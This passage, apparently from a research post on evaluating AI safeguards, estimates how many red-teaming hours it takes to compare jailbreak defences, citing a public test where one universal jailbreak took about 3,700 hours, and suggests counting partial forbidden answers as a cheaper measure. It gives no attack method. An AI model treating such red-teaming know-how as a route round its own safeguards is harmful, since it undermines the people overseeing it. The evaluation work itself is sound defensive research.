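For weak defences, this wouldn't take much work. If two defences each take about seven hours to break, ten teams per defence would need about 140 hours, enough to detect a roughly 2.5-fold difference in the time needed to break them. But Anthropic's public test produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, so the same comparison between two defences of that strength would take about 74,000 hours. Researchers could instead count how often teams get one or a few forbidden answers, which happens much more often. They would have to check on weaker models that defences that do well on this easier measure also take longer to break completely.
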